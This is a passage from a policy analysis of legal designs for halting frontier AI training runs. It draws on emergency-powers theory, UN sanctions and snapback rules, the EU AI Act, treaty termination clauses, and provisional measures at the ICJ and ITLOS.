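A training halt restricts companies rather than detaining people, so parts of the argument, including a legal one, no longer apply. Ackerman accepts that an American Congress should not normally make it harder for later ones to pass laws. He makes an exception for habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, because the Constitution allows Congress to suspend it only in cases of rebellion or invasion, and a rising threshold helps keep suspensions rare. Taxation, by contrast, is routine business for Congress under the Constitution, and in the 1990s he campaigned against a House rule that required a 60 percent majority for tax increases. Regulating an industry is much closer to taxation. An American statute with an escalating supermajority for training halts could therefore not rely on his best constitutional argument, although a treaty creating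 an international agency could specify the thresholds.

Ackerman also distinguishes between relief after a disaster and prevention of another attack. In an epidemic or a ruined city, officials may have to seize property or impose quarantine. He worries less about these powers because officials are unlikely to treat the people affected as political enemies. He would let the government act fast and do justice to them afterwards. An AI developer under a halt is more like the owner of requisitioned property than a terrorism suspect, even though the halt is preventive.

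Ackerman would not exempt businesses from a terrorism emergency. His reply to Cole lists temporary business closures and bans on selling particular goods among the powers an emergency law might include. Cole had argued that different powers need different time limits, and Ackerman concedes that it might be wasteful to build checkpoints around the country's reservoirs and abandon them two months later. He would still have Congress renew or end the whole package in one vote, because the public can follow one vote but not a dozen. This is a reason to include a business closure in the same vote as the mass arrests it accompanies, but there is less reason to demand 80 percent for a closure imposed alone, since the public then has only one measure to follow.

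The argument from growing harm applies in part to developers. A week's delay may do a developer very little harm, but over six months it may lose its lead over rivals and some of its best engineers. Money can make up for much of that loss, but not for much of the harm of six months in a cell. Ackerman would compensate innocent detainees from the security services' own budgets, to give those services a reason to release people quickly. A regulator that had to compensate developers would have a similar reason to lift unnecessary halts. It might also be afraid to order necessary ones, since the bill for stopping a very large training run could be enormous.

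His fear that emergency powers will become normal is mostly about detention. A democracy has good reason to fear the police routinely holding people on suspicion. But permanent safety rules for companies are already an ordinary part of government, and if a halt proved necessary for years, the legislature could replace it with a licensing law. The abuse to watch for is that a government might halt one developer to help another that it favoured. Requiring opposition votes to renew a halt would give some protection against that.

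The effects on the government and on individual legislators do not depend on detention. A government that expected to need opposition votes would probably halt fewer models and explain its reasons more carefully. Legislators could vote for the first halt and change their minds as more test results came in. Opposition control of the oversight committees might be even more useful here than in a terrorism case, because the results are technical and often confidential. Without it, the agency that ordered the halt would choose what legislators saw. But such committees would work just as well under a simple majority rule.

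The plan's separate time limit for each detainee also transfers easily. Even if the emergency continued, Ackerman would make prosecutors produce hard evidence against each person after 45 to 60 days or let them go. A halt could work the same way. The legislature would decide whether the emergency continued, and the agency would have to justify halting each developer's model by a fixed date.

Requiring an actual attack would defeat the purpose of a training halt, which is to act before anyone has built a model that nobody can recall. A halt would have to rest on a warning, and Ackerman's objection that officials can always find a secret report of danger would then apply. Letting outside experts repeat the tests behind the warning would answer part of that objection.

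The case for a rising threshold also depends on the need for a restriction falling with time, as it often does after an attack. Ackerman argues that officials and the public understand the risk better after each quiet month, and the police have had longer to find the conspirators. He compares preventive detention to a quarantine after a virus escapes from a laboratory in New Mexico. Tests cannot detect the infection for sixty days, so officials isolate the neighbours until they can tell who is infected. With a dangerous AI model, waiting achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time to test it or build safeguards. If that work takes nine months and the threshold reaches 80 percent at month 6, just over a fifth of a legislature, or a few governments in a council of states, could let the training run resume even though the danger had not changed.

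## The case for keeping a restriction until the danger is shown to have passed

Some people conclude from cases like this that restrictions should not have deadlines. They argue that the arrival of a date is no evidence that a danger has gone, so if the danger is severe and the harm could not be undone, a restriction should continue until the people who want to resume the activity show that it is safe. Drug regulators already work this way. A manufacturer cannot sell a new medicine just because the regulator has spent a long time reviewing the trial results.

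Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on the largest training runs. The ban is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They fear that such a system would cause human extinction because nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. They write that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, the paper proposes preparing for a halt of decades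 and letting world leaders shorten it if alignment research goes well.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if someone could guarantee their safety and they were under strong democratic control. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI thinks nobody should ever train such systems.

### Endings tied to a condition

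A rule can apply this view most directly by naming a condition and someone to certify that it has been met. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) gives examples from United Nations sanctions. In 1995 the Security Council decided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden to a country that had indicted him.

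Each condition was a single observable act, and one official had to confirm it. Even so, the Taliban could no longer meet theirs after bin Laden died in 2011. The Council changed those sanctions in later resolutions, but under the original condition alone they could have lasted forever.

The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest are much harder to certify. They include an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving the problems it takes on, and a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power, each of which would make the halt harder to end.

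The agreement would have unlimited duration. A conference would review it every three years, but no vote would be needed to renew it. Raising its limits on training would require consensus in an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either government alone could keep the halt in force. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them.

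If inspectors monitoring a training run permitted under the agreement found worrying abilities, the agreement's technical body could pause the run "until it deems it safe" to continue, with no deadline. But each council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could presumably cancel the pause. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also tighten the general limits immediately, but those changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. So even people who want the main halt to last until the danger has passed would make emergency additions to it temporary.

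AI companies also use conditions in their voluntary policies on when they would stop development. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta would pause work on a model that seemed uniquely able to make a catastrophic scenario possible, while it investigated whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. The evaluation gives Meta half marks for this policy and recommends more detail on how it would stop development. Another weakness is that Meta itself would decide whether the barriers were sufficient, and it would have a commercial reason to find that they were.

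### The reverse veto

A reverse vote, which keeps a measure going unless a majority ends it, needs no written condition. The Security Council's ordinary voting procedure creates an extreme version of this rule. A decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If a resolution has no end date, the Council normally has to pass another one to undo it, and any permanent member can veto that.

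As Galbraith explains, the legal scholar David Caron named this problem the "reverse veto" in 1993. After the first Gulf War, for instance, the United States could stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. Caron proposed writing a special voting rule into each resolution, so that a supermajority of the Council could end the measure without the agreement of every permanent member. If ending it took ten votes, a restriction would survive only while at least six of the fifteen members declined to end it. Opponents of the restriction would still need ten votes, but one government could no longer keep it in force for its own purposes.

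The MIRI agreement deliberately gives the United States and China a reverse veto each. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was closer to Caron's idea. A council of 15 countries could have changed the training limits by simple majority, or eight votes if all took part. Scher and colleagues prefer a smaller council because it reflects where power over AI lies and can respond faster. A smaller council may be better for tightening the limits in a crisis, but it gives a government that benefits from the halt a simple way to prolong the halt.

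### The Iran snapback

The Security Council has also used the veto to bring a restriction back. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The countries most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure that the Council would agree to new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The negotiators therefore wrote a rule, known as the snapback, into the Council's Resolution 2231. UN News (2025) and Galbraith describe how it worked:

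1. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant breach.

2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.

3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

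The vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notifications on 28 August 2025, according to the draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, an online encyclopaedia. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' official summary, *10,001st Meeting*, lists four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026 to give diplomacy more time. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) reports that the Council rejected this proposal too. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

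The resolution on 19 September fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. The default still decided the outcome, because if the three European countries had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, either Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The snapback itself also had a deadline. Galbraith notes that Resolution 2231 would expire after ten years, and that the old sanctions would then stay lifted for good. The expiry date fell in October 2025, and the three countries acted less than two months before it. A right to restore a restriction can evidently go unused for years and then become urgent because it is about to expire.

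The snapback could make lifting a training halt less risky. Galbraith argues that hesitant governments will more readily accept a decision they can later undo. Governments that fear resuming training too early might therefore agree to a trial period if they could restore the halt by giving notice. Galbraith breaks such a rule into three parts: who can trigger it, what they must believe or show, and how soon it takes effect. The first and third parts of the Iran version would suit a training halt badly. One government could restore the halt to hold back a rival's companies, and the thirty-day delay might give a developer time to finish the training run in question. Galbraith thinks most future resolutions should require more than one country to trigger the snapback, which would help with the first problem, but the second would require a delay of days rather than weeks.

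### When silence confirms a measure

Under Article 79 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a restriction can also become lasting because nobody objects to it. If a national regulator finds that an AI system on the market presents a risk and breaks the rules, it tells the company to correct the problem within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the regulator must take provisional measures, such as banning the system in its own country or ordering a recall, and notify the European Commission and the other member states.

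Other countries' regulators and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system involves a practice the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects in time, the law treats the measure as justified and it stays in place. If any of them objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The country must withdraw the measure if the Commission finds it unjustified. If the Commission upholds it, the other member states must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

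Confirming a ban when nobody objects within three months avoids votes on undisputed bans, and a single objection is enough to force a decision by a fixed date. But silence may only mean that nobody looked, since a small regulator with a full workload has little reason to study a ban in another country. Three months without an objection is therefore poor evidence that the ban was right. Article 79 covers AI systems on the market, so it is a model for confirming a training halt but gives no power to order one.

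Some rules let a developer proceed if the regulator does not reply. In the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a country would report any medium-sized training run to an international agency, and the run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. The agency could extend that period repeatedly by giving notice. Scher and colleagues removed this rule from their later agreement, under which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve such a run in writing before it starts. Their version better fits the view that a restriction should stay until the danger is shown to have passed, because a backlog of reviews could not let a dangerous run begin.

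### What Finke found in other treaties

In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a treaty limiting AI should end. He looked for precedents in nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most of the relevant clauses deal with a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

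Some of the treaties had a fixed term. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for 15 years and could be extended by five years at a time. Others had no time limit, but a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on those grounds in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many of the other parties still do not accept that the withdrawal was valid.

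Finke's survey shows that drafters rarely try to set a condition for success, but not that such conditions fail. Several of the treaties in the survey were permanent bans, so a condition for ending them would make little sense. The UN sanctions that Galbraith describes are closer to a temporary halt, and some of them did have conditions for ending.

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would raise the cap in steps as conditions were met. No country could switch off another's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

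Finke then proposes four tests for a condition, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: does it track the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to keep the cap in place?

2. Preservation of sovereignty: does a country keep a plausible way out if its view of AI changes? Without one, it may simply break the agreement.

3. Verifiability: can everyone tell when the condition has been met?

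4. Precedent: have earlier treaties used something similar with success?

His ratings of the candidates are as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
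| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but its passing is weak evidence that the risk has fallen, and developers who expected the cap to expire could prepare to speed up. An absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because the accident record of today's models is a poor guide to stronger ones, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause an incident on purpose. Another possible condition is a global AI project, which would let governments decide together how fast to go. But if a particular country had to join before the cap could end, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

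Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke considers several ways to measure it. A council of experts could judge the overall risk, although governments might not accept its judgement. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, or explain its outputs fully in concepts that people can understand. Each government might have to publish plans for dealing with job losses and international tension.

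A more practical option is to pay people to attack a system's safeguards. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers. Many succeeded on some of the ten test questions, but none on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a halt that ended after the first test would have ended too soon.

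Finke recommends postponing the choice of a condition because none is good enough yet. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed countries to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them afterwards.

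A country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about that long, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could develop advanced AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This compromise gives up more of the original view than it first appears to. An extension needs agreement, so if the parties agree on nothing, the cap seems to end after five years. A government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to end. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories might be able to approve the conditions without the rest, which would make this harder unless that government was in the group.

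### A halt with no agreed test of safety

The main objection to waiting for proof of safety is that nobody has agreed what would count as proof. A halt could then last indefinitely, even if the danger had passed. It might also slow the research needed to end it, because researchers learn about alignment partly by studying capable models. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Their agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but officials would have to approve them.

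PauseAI replies that if nobody can make these systems safe, a permanent ban is the right result. That position is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think the danger is great enough to justify one.

Scher and colleagues reply that an open-ended halt need not be long, since leaders can end it as soon as they are satisfied. They also admit that it may end too soon. If a secret project came close to building superintelligence, leaders would have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. This is a serious concession, because abandoning the agreement then would end the halt at the most dangerous moment, with no safety condition met.

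Finke is more hopeful that experts will come to agree as the risks become clearer, and suggests surveying them in the United States and China. He also asks AI companies to build on their current conditions for releasing a model to define conditions sufficient for lifting a halt. Another possibility is to ban dangerous abilities directly instead of limiting computing power. Such a ban would not need relaxing, but it would require a reliable way to measure those abilities, which regulators do not have.

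The objection is weaker against a halt on a single training run. Suppose an evaluation finds that a half-trained model can break into hospital computer systems. The agency that orders the halt could state in advance which safeguards the developer must add, who will try to break them and for how long, and which outside laboratory will certify the result. Those conditions would be closer to the sanctions of 1995 than to a worldwide consensus on alignment. The developer would still carry the burden of proof but would know what it had to prove. If the agency could not describe any result that would satisfy it, the halt would in effect be a permanent ban, and the legislature should debate it as one.

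## The case for a court order that holds matters still during an investigation

An agency that wrote those conditions would also be judging whether its own halt should continue. Another approach gives the first decision to an impartial body, usually a court, which applies a legal test instead of taking a political vote. At this stage, the judges decide only whether one side could do irreversible damage before anyone has had time to find out whether the restriction is right. If so, they order the parties to leave things as they are until the investigation ends.

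Ordinary courts routinely issue such orders. A judge may forbid an owner to demolish a house until a trial has settled whether the law protects it, because a ruling in favour of protection would be useless if the house had already been demolished.

A court order tied to the investigation lasts until the investigators reach a decision, whichever way it goes. A measure with a fixed deadline can run out while they are halfway through their work, and an open-ended ban has no set end. The first decision is also easier, because a judge can often tell that a mistake would be permanent without knowing who is right.

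### Provisional measures at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the main court of the United Nations and hears disputes between states. Article 41 of the *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* lets it indicate provisional measures to preserve either side's rights "if it considers that circumstances so require". The Statute contains no further test, so the judges have developed one. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, a study of every request up to the end of 2024, list five conditions, all of which a request must normally meet:

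1. Apparent jurisdiction. At first sight, the Court must have the power to hear the case.

2. Plausible rights. The state making the request must plausibly have the rights it wants to protect.

3. A link. The measures it asks for must protect those rights.

4. Irreparable harm. Without the measures, the rights might suffer damage that a final judgment could not repair, for instance by awarding money.

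5. Urgency. The risk must be real and imminent.

Judges disagree most about the second condition. In some cases the Court has asked only whether the claimed right has a possible basis in law. In most recent cases it has also looked for evidence that the other side is violating the right. When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, the Court relied on United Nations reports of atrocities as well as the text of the Genocide Convention. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (October 2025) argues that the Court now applies the five conditions selectively, which makes its decisions hard to predict. If so, the legal test improves on a vote less than it first appears to, although judges do have to publish their reasons.

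For decades, lawyers also doubted whether states had to obey these orders. *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002) points to the rather weak verb "indicate" in Article 41. The Court settled the question in a case about two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, whom Arizona had sentenced to death. Nobody had told them promptly that they could contact the German consulate. *ICJ Finds Against U.S. in Consular Convention Case* (Zagaris, 2001) reports that Germany sued and asked for provisional measures on 2 March 1999. By then Arizona had executed Karl, and Walter was due to die the next day. On 3 March the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop Walter's execution, but Arizona executed him that day.

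In *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a binding order. It reasoned that a court set up to settle disputes must be able to stop the parties from making its judgments pointless. The Court had never before held such orders to be binding, according to its press release, *The Court finds that the United States has breached its obligations* (2001).

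States now ask the Court for provisional measures more often. By 1970 only two of its 40 cases had included a request, but by March 2024 the figure was 60 out of 164. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that since 2001 the judges have granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The judges have also become markedly less willing to grant requests in disputes without armed fighting or an imminent threat to life. The study cannot prove that the LaGrand ruling caused these changes, but judges have good reason to be more careful with a binding order, as seven of them pointed out in a joint dissent in 2008.

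The Court can revoke or change an order if the situation changes. Its rules do not define how much change is enough, so the judges use their discretion, as a judge's opinion published by the ICJ (2022) explains. A 2019 amendment clarified that they can act without a request from either side, according to *The International Court of Justice amends its Rules*, a note by the law firm Fietta. A joint declaration discussed on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that revoking an order affects only the future. A state that disobeyed the order while it was in force would therefore still have broken the law.

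### The Law of the Sea Tribunal and the southern bluefin tuna

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has wider powers. Under Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), it can order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, so it can protect something that belongs to neither side. It can order these measures only at a party's request and after giving both sides a chance to be heard, and the parties must comply promptly.

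Article 290 also applies before a tribunal has been formed to hear the case. States often send disputes under the convention to arbitration, and appointing the arbitrators takes time. If the parties cannot agree within two weeks on a court to consider interim measures, ITLOS may order them. It must find that the future arbitral tribunal would apparently have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait. Once the arbitrators are appointed, they can confirm, change or revoke the order.

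ITLOS used this power in 1999 in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna. Australia, Japan and New Zealand managed the fishery through a joint commission under a 1993 agreement, and each had a national allocation. All three accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history but disagreed about how to conserve it. Japan wanted to catch extra fish as an experiment, which it said was necessary for a more reliable estimate of the stock's ability to recover. Australia and New Zealand said the extra catch could endanger the stock and would take Japan over its allocation.

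Japan ran a pilot programme in 1998 and planned three annual programmes after it. The first began in early June 1999, according to an ITLOS press release, *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures* (1999). On 15 July, Australia and New Zealand started arbitration and asked Japan to accept interim limits. Japan did not agree within two weeks, so they faxed requests to ITLOS on 30 July.

The tribunal's order, *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), records that Japan filed its response on 9 August. Japan argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, that it arose under the 1993 agreement rather than the sea convention, and that nothing was urgent. If the judges acted, Japan wanted them to order six months of negotiations and send any remaining disagreement to a panel of independent scientists. Hearings ran from 18 to 20 August. Australia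 and New Zealand called one expert, John Beddington of Imperial College London, whom a lawyer for Japan cross-examined.

The 22 judges issued their order on 27 August. They wrote that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but found that measures were urgently needed to prevent the stock from declining further. By 18 votes to 4, they limited the countries to their last agreed annual catches, which were 5,265 tonnes for Australia, 6,065 for Japan and 420 for New Zealand. By 20 votes to 2, they banned each country from experimental fishing unless the other two agreed or the fish counted against its national allocation. They also told the three governments to resume negotiations and to report on their compliance by 6 October.

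The rule on experiments was a sensible compromise. Japan had in effect argued that it needed to catch more fish to find out whether larger catches were safe. The judges let it do the research as long as its total catch did not rise. Other countries' catches had grown considerably since 1996, but the judges could do little about them beyond telling the three parties to seek agreements with those countries.

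The urgency of the matter is less clear. Japan had promised to end that year's programme by 31 August, four days after the order. The order therefore mattered mainly for how Japan counted its 1999 catch and for the programmes planned for the next two years. Judge Vukas, who voted against every measure, thought the urgency requirement had not been met.

On 4 August 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order. *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*, a report on the New Zealand news site Scoop, gives the reaction of the Australian attorney-general, Daryl Williams. He said the arbitrators had accepted that the dispute involved the sea convention but found that a clause in the 1993 agreement ruled out using the convention's procedures. They added that the parties could not simply disregard the effects of the interim order.

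The order had restricted three national fleets for more than eleven months, based on a jurisdiction that turned out not to exist. No tribunal decided whether the experiment was dangerous. Supporters of interim orders can reply that this one kept catches down while the governments had a chance to negotiate. The governments did settle in May 2001, but the dates do not show whether they would have done so without the order.

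### Speed, duration and compliance

International courts can issue interim orders within weeks but may take years to decide a case. *The World Courts Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) recounts that Ukraine went to the ICJ two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, arguing that Russia had justified the war with false allegations of genocide. Ukraine had an order within three weeks. The Gambia obtained an order against Myanmar in January 2020, but hearings on the merits did not open until January 2026 (ICJ, 2025).

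| Case | Request | Order | Wait | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 day | Judgment in June 2001 |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 days | Arbitrators revoked the order in August 2000 |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 days | Merits hearings in January 2026 |
| Ukraine v. Russia (genocide allegations) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 days | Court found it lacked jurisdiction over two core claims |
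| South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 days | Further orders in March and May 2024 |

The Court could act within a day in LaGrand because nobody disputed the essential fact that Arizona had set a date for an execution. When the judges had to hear both sides on disputed facts, they took between two and a half weeks and two and a half months.

Before 2001, states frequently ignored the ICJ's orders, and *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) gives examples from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. According to *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, states have complied only about half the time since the court ruled in LaGrand (2001) that its orders are binding, and the rate is falling.

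The Irish news site The Journal (2024) reported in January that Russia had never complied with the International Court of Justice's 2022 order to stop its invasion. The Court made three orders in 2024 about Israel's conduct in Gaza, and a July 2024 post on Verfassungsblog describes Israel's non-compliance as persistent, although Israel denies breaking international law. Venezuela, which claims a large part of Guyana, has ignored the Court more openly. In December 2023 it held a referendum on the territory two days after the Court ordered it not to change the situation there. Magliveras (2025) treats the referendum as an apparent breach, and notes that Guyana never complained to the Court about it and that the judges did not raise it themselves. Venezuela said that it "categorically rejects" the Court's second order, made in May 2025.

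These cases are about wars and territory, where governments are least likely to obey a court, so a rate of one half may understate what an order could achieve in a less contentious dispute. The estimate is also uncertain because outsiders have had little information. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) notes that the Court had never published a state's report on its own compliance, despite asking for many. Since 2 February 2026 its rules have required it to publish them in most cases. Publicity may shame some governments into complying, but it may lead others not to report or to write their reports as propaganda.

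The Court has also become firmer about breaches. In 2017 it ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia had banned. Russia kept the ban, and in January 2024 the Court held that it had broken the order, even though Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination. A party that ignores an interim order is therefore in breach even if it later wins the main argument.

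### A court order to stop a training run

Unlike the ICJ, a national court could fine a company or jail its directors for disobeying an order. The compliance figures are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a court in a developer's own country ordered a halt. They are much more relevant to an international order against a government that is training a model itself or protecting a company that is.

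A court would need to define irreparable harm carefully. Training a model does not usually hurt anyone by itself. The permanent damage would come if someone stole or published the finished model, or if the model could act outside the developer's computers during the run. Under the ICJ's test of urgency, a judge might well let the training continue and order the developer to keep the model locked away. In 2006 the ICJ rejected Argentina's request for measures against two pulp mills on a river it shares with Uruguay because the matter was not urgent enough. In an earlier case, the ICJ let Denmark keep building a bridge but warned that Denmark did so at its own risk. A court could give an AI developer the same warning and order it to delete the model later, but this would work only if no copy had left the developer's premises.

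The developer's losses are mostly money, which courts normally regard as repairable. Once an applicant has shown a plausible danger of something permanent, the test therefore favours a halt. A developer could object that this makes the test too easy to pass, since any story about an AI catastrophe ends in irreparable harm. That seems right, so courts would have to rely mainly on the conditions of plausibility and urgency to reject weak applications. A judge should ask what this particular model did, in which test, and what could go wrong before the investigation ends.

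Only states can bring cases to the ICJ, and a state would have to identify a right of its own that another country's training run threatened. Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a better model, because the applicant can rely on serious harm to the marine environment. An AI treaty could likewise let a court act to prevent serious harm to the public. The treaty would also have to specify which court had jurisdiction and whether other agreements could displace it. Otherwise, a halt might be revoked for lack of jurisdiction, as the tuna limits were.

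Within one country, the regulator is the obvious applicant. Letting anyone apply would catch dangers the regulator had missed, but it would also let a developer try to stop a rival's training run. The ICJ's president raised a similar concern in a 2025 speech quoted by Saengkrai and Yüksel, warning states not to use provisional measures as a "litigation tactic". A safer rule would let employees and outside researchers take their evidence to the regulator, and go to court only if it failed to respond within a few days.

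A judge could not decide in a few days whether a model might cause a catastrophe. ITLOS could not settle the science of tuna stocks in four weeks, even though both sides agreed that the stock was severely depleted. A developer would probably dispute the danger itself. But a judge with an independent expert could quickly answer narrower questions, such as whether the worrying result appears again when a second laboratory repeats the test, whether the developer has followed its own security plan, and when the run will finish. If the developer says that only more training will show whether the model is safe, the court could follow the example of the tuna order by allowing a fixed amount of computation for safety tests and forbidding the rest.

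Even a few weeks may be too slow, since some training runs could finish before the hearing. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a run for several days on its own authority, and the halt would lapse unless a court confirmed it. The court would play the role that the legislature plays in a confirmation vote.

### Who pays if the order proves wrong

International courts offer little guidance on compensation. When a state breaks an order, the ICJ has usually only declared the breach. Nicaragua violated a 2011 order in a border dispute, which forced Costa Rica to return for a second one. The Court accepted this in 2015 but refused to make Nicaragua pay for the extra proceedings. Four judges objected that Nicaragua should bear the cost of the hearing its disobedience had made necessary. Scholars disagree about whether breaking an order should by itself entitle the other side to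 compensation.

A party that obeys a mistaken order is in an even weaker position. When the arbitrators revoked the tuna limits, they did not make Australia or New Zealand compensate Japan for fish its fleet had not caught.

National courts have a better rule for private disputes. In England, someone who asks for an interim injunction must usually promise to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be unjustified, and American federal courts generally require a security payment. But both systems often exempt public authorities, because a regulator that feared a large bill might not enforce the law. As a compromise for training halts, a public fund could compensate the developer for idle chips and staff, but not for lost profits. Payment could depend on whether the investigation cleared the model and whether the developer obeyed the order and cooperated. A private applicant,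 such as a rival, should have to make the usual promise.

### A deadline for the investigation

An order that lasts as long as the inquiry can last for years. The order about the Mejlis was in force for almost seven years before the Court gave judgment, and a halt that long would end most AI projects. The investigators may also have no reason to finish. Once a regulator has obtained its halt, it can avoid the risk of clearing a dangerous model by asking for more tests, and the developer cannot point to any vote or date at which the halt should have ended.

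The deadline should therefore apply to the investigation. Governments already accept this in other fields. Provisional trade safeguards, for example, last at most 200 days while officials investigate a rise in imports. Japan's request for six months of talks followed by a decision from independent scientists would have given the tuna dispute a similar timetable. A court that halted a training run could set the date for a final report based on how long the necessary evaluations take, and require a progress report halfway.

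If the regulator missed the deadline, it would have to apply again, explain the delay and show that the danger was still plausible, or the halt would lapse. A developer might then try to stall until the deadline passed, so any time it spends withholding the model or its test records should not count toward the limit.

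## The case that formal limits do little

All of these rules assume that officials stop when the time runs out. But the regulator might keep a halt in place past its deadline, claiming that the clock started later than the developer thinks, or that the halt is now a "safety review" under another law. Somebody would then have to stop the regulator, and sceptics doubt that anyone would, though their reasons and conclusions differ.

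### Why legislatures and courts give way

*Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, compares the American responses to the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that both times Congress and the courts left the main decisions to the executive because they had no realistic alternative. Their explanation comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar years who later joined the Nazi party. They drop most of his philosophy but keep his claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis.

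Before a crisis, nobody knows who will gain or lose from an emergency law. That should make a fair law easier to write, but it also gives parties little reason to put one ahead of other business. Once the crisis starts, a legislature with hundreds of members, two chambers and many committees can't keep up with events.

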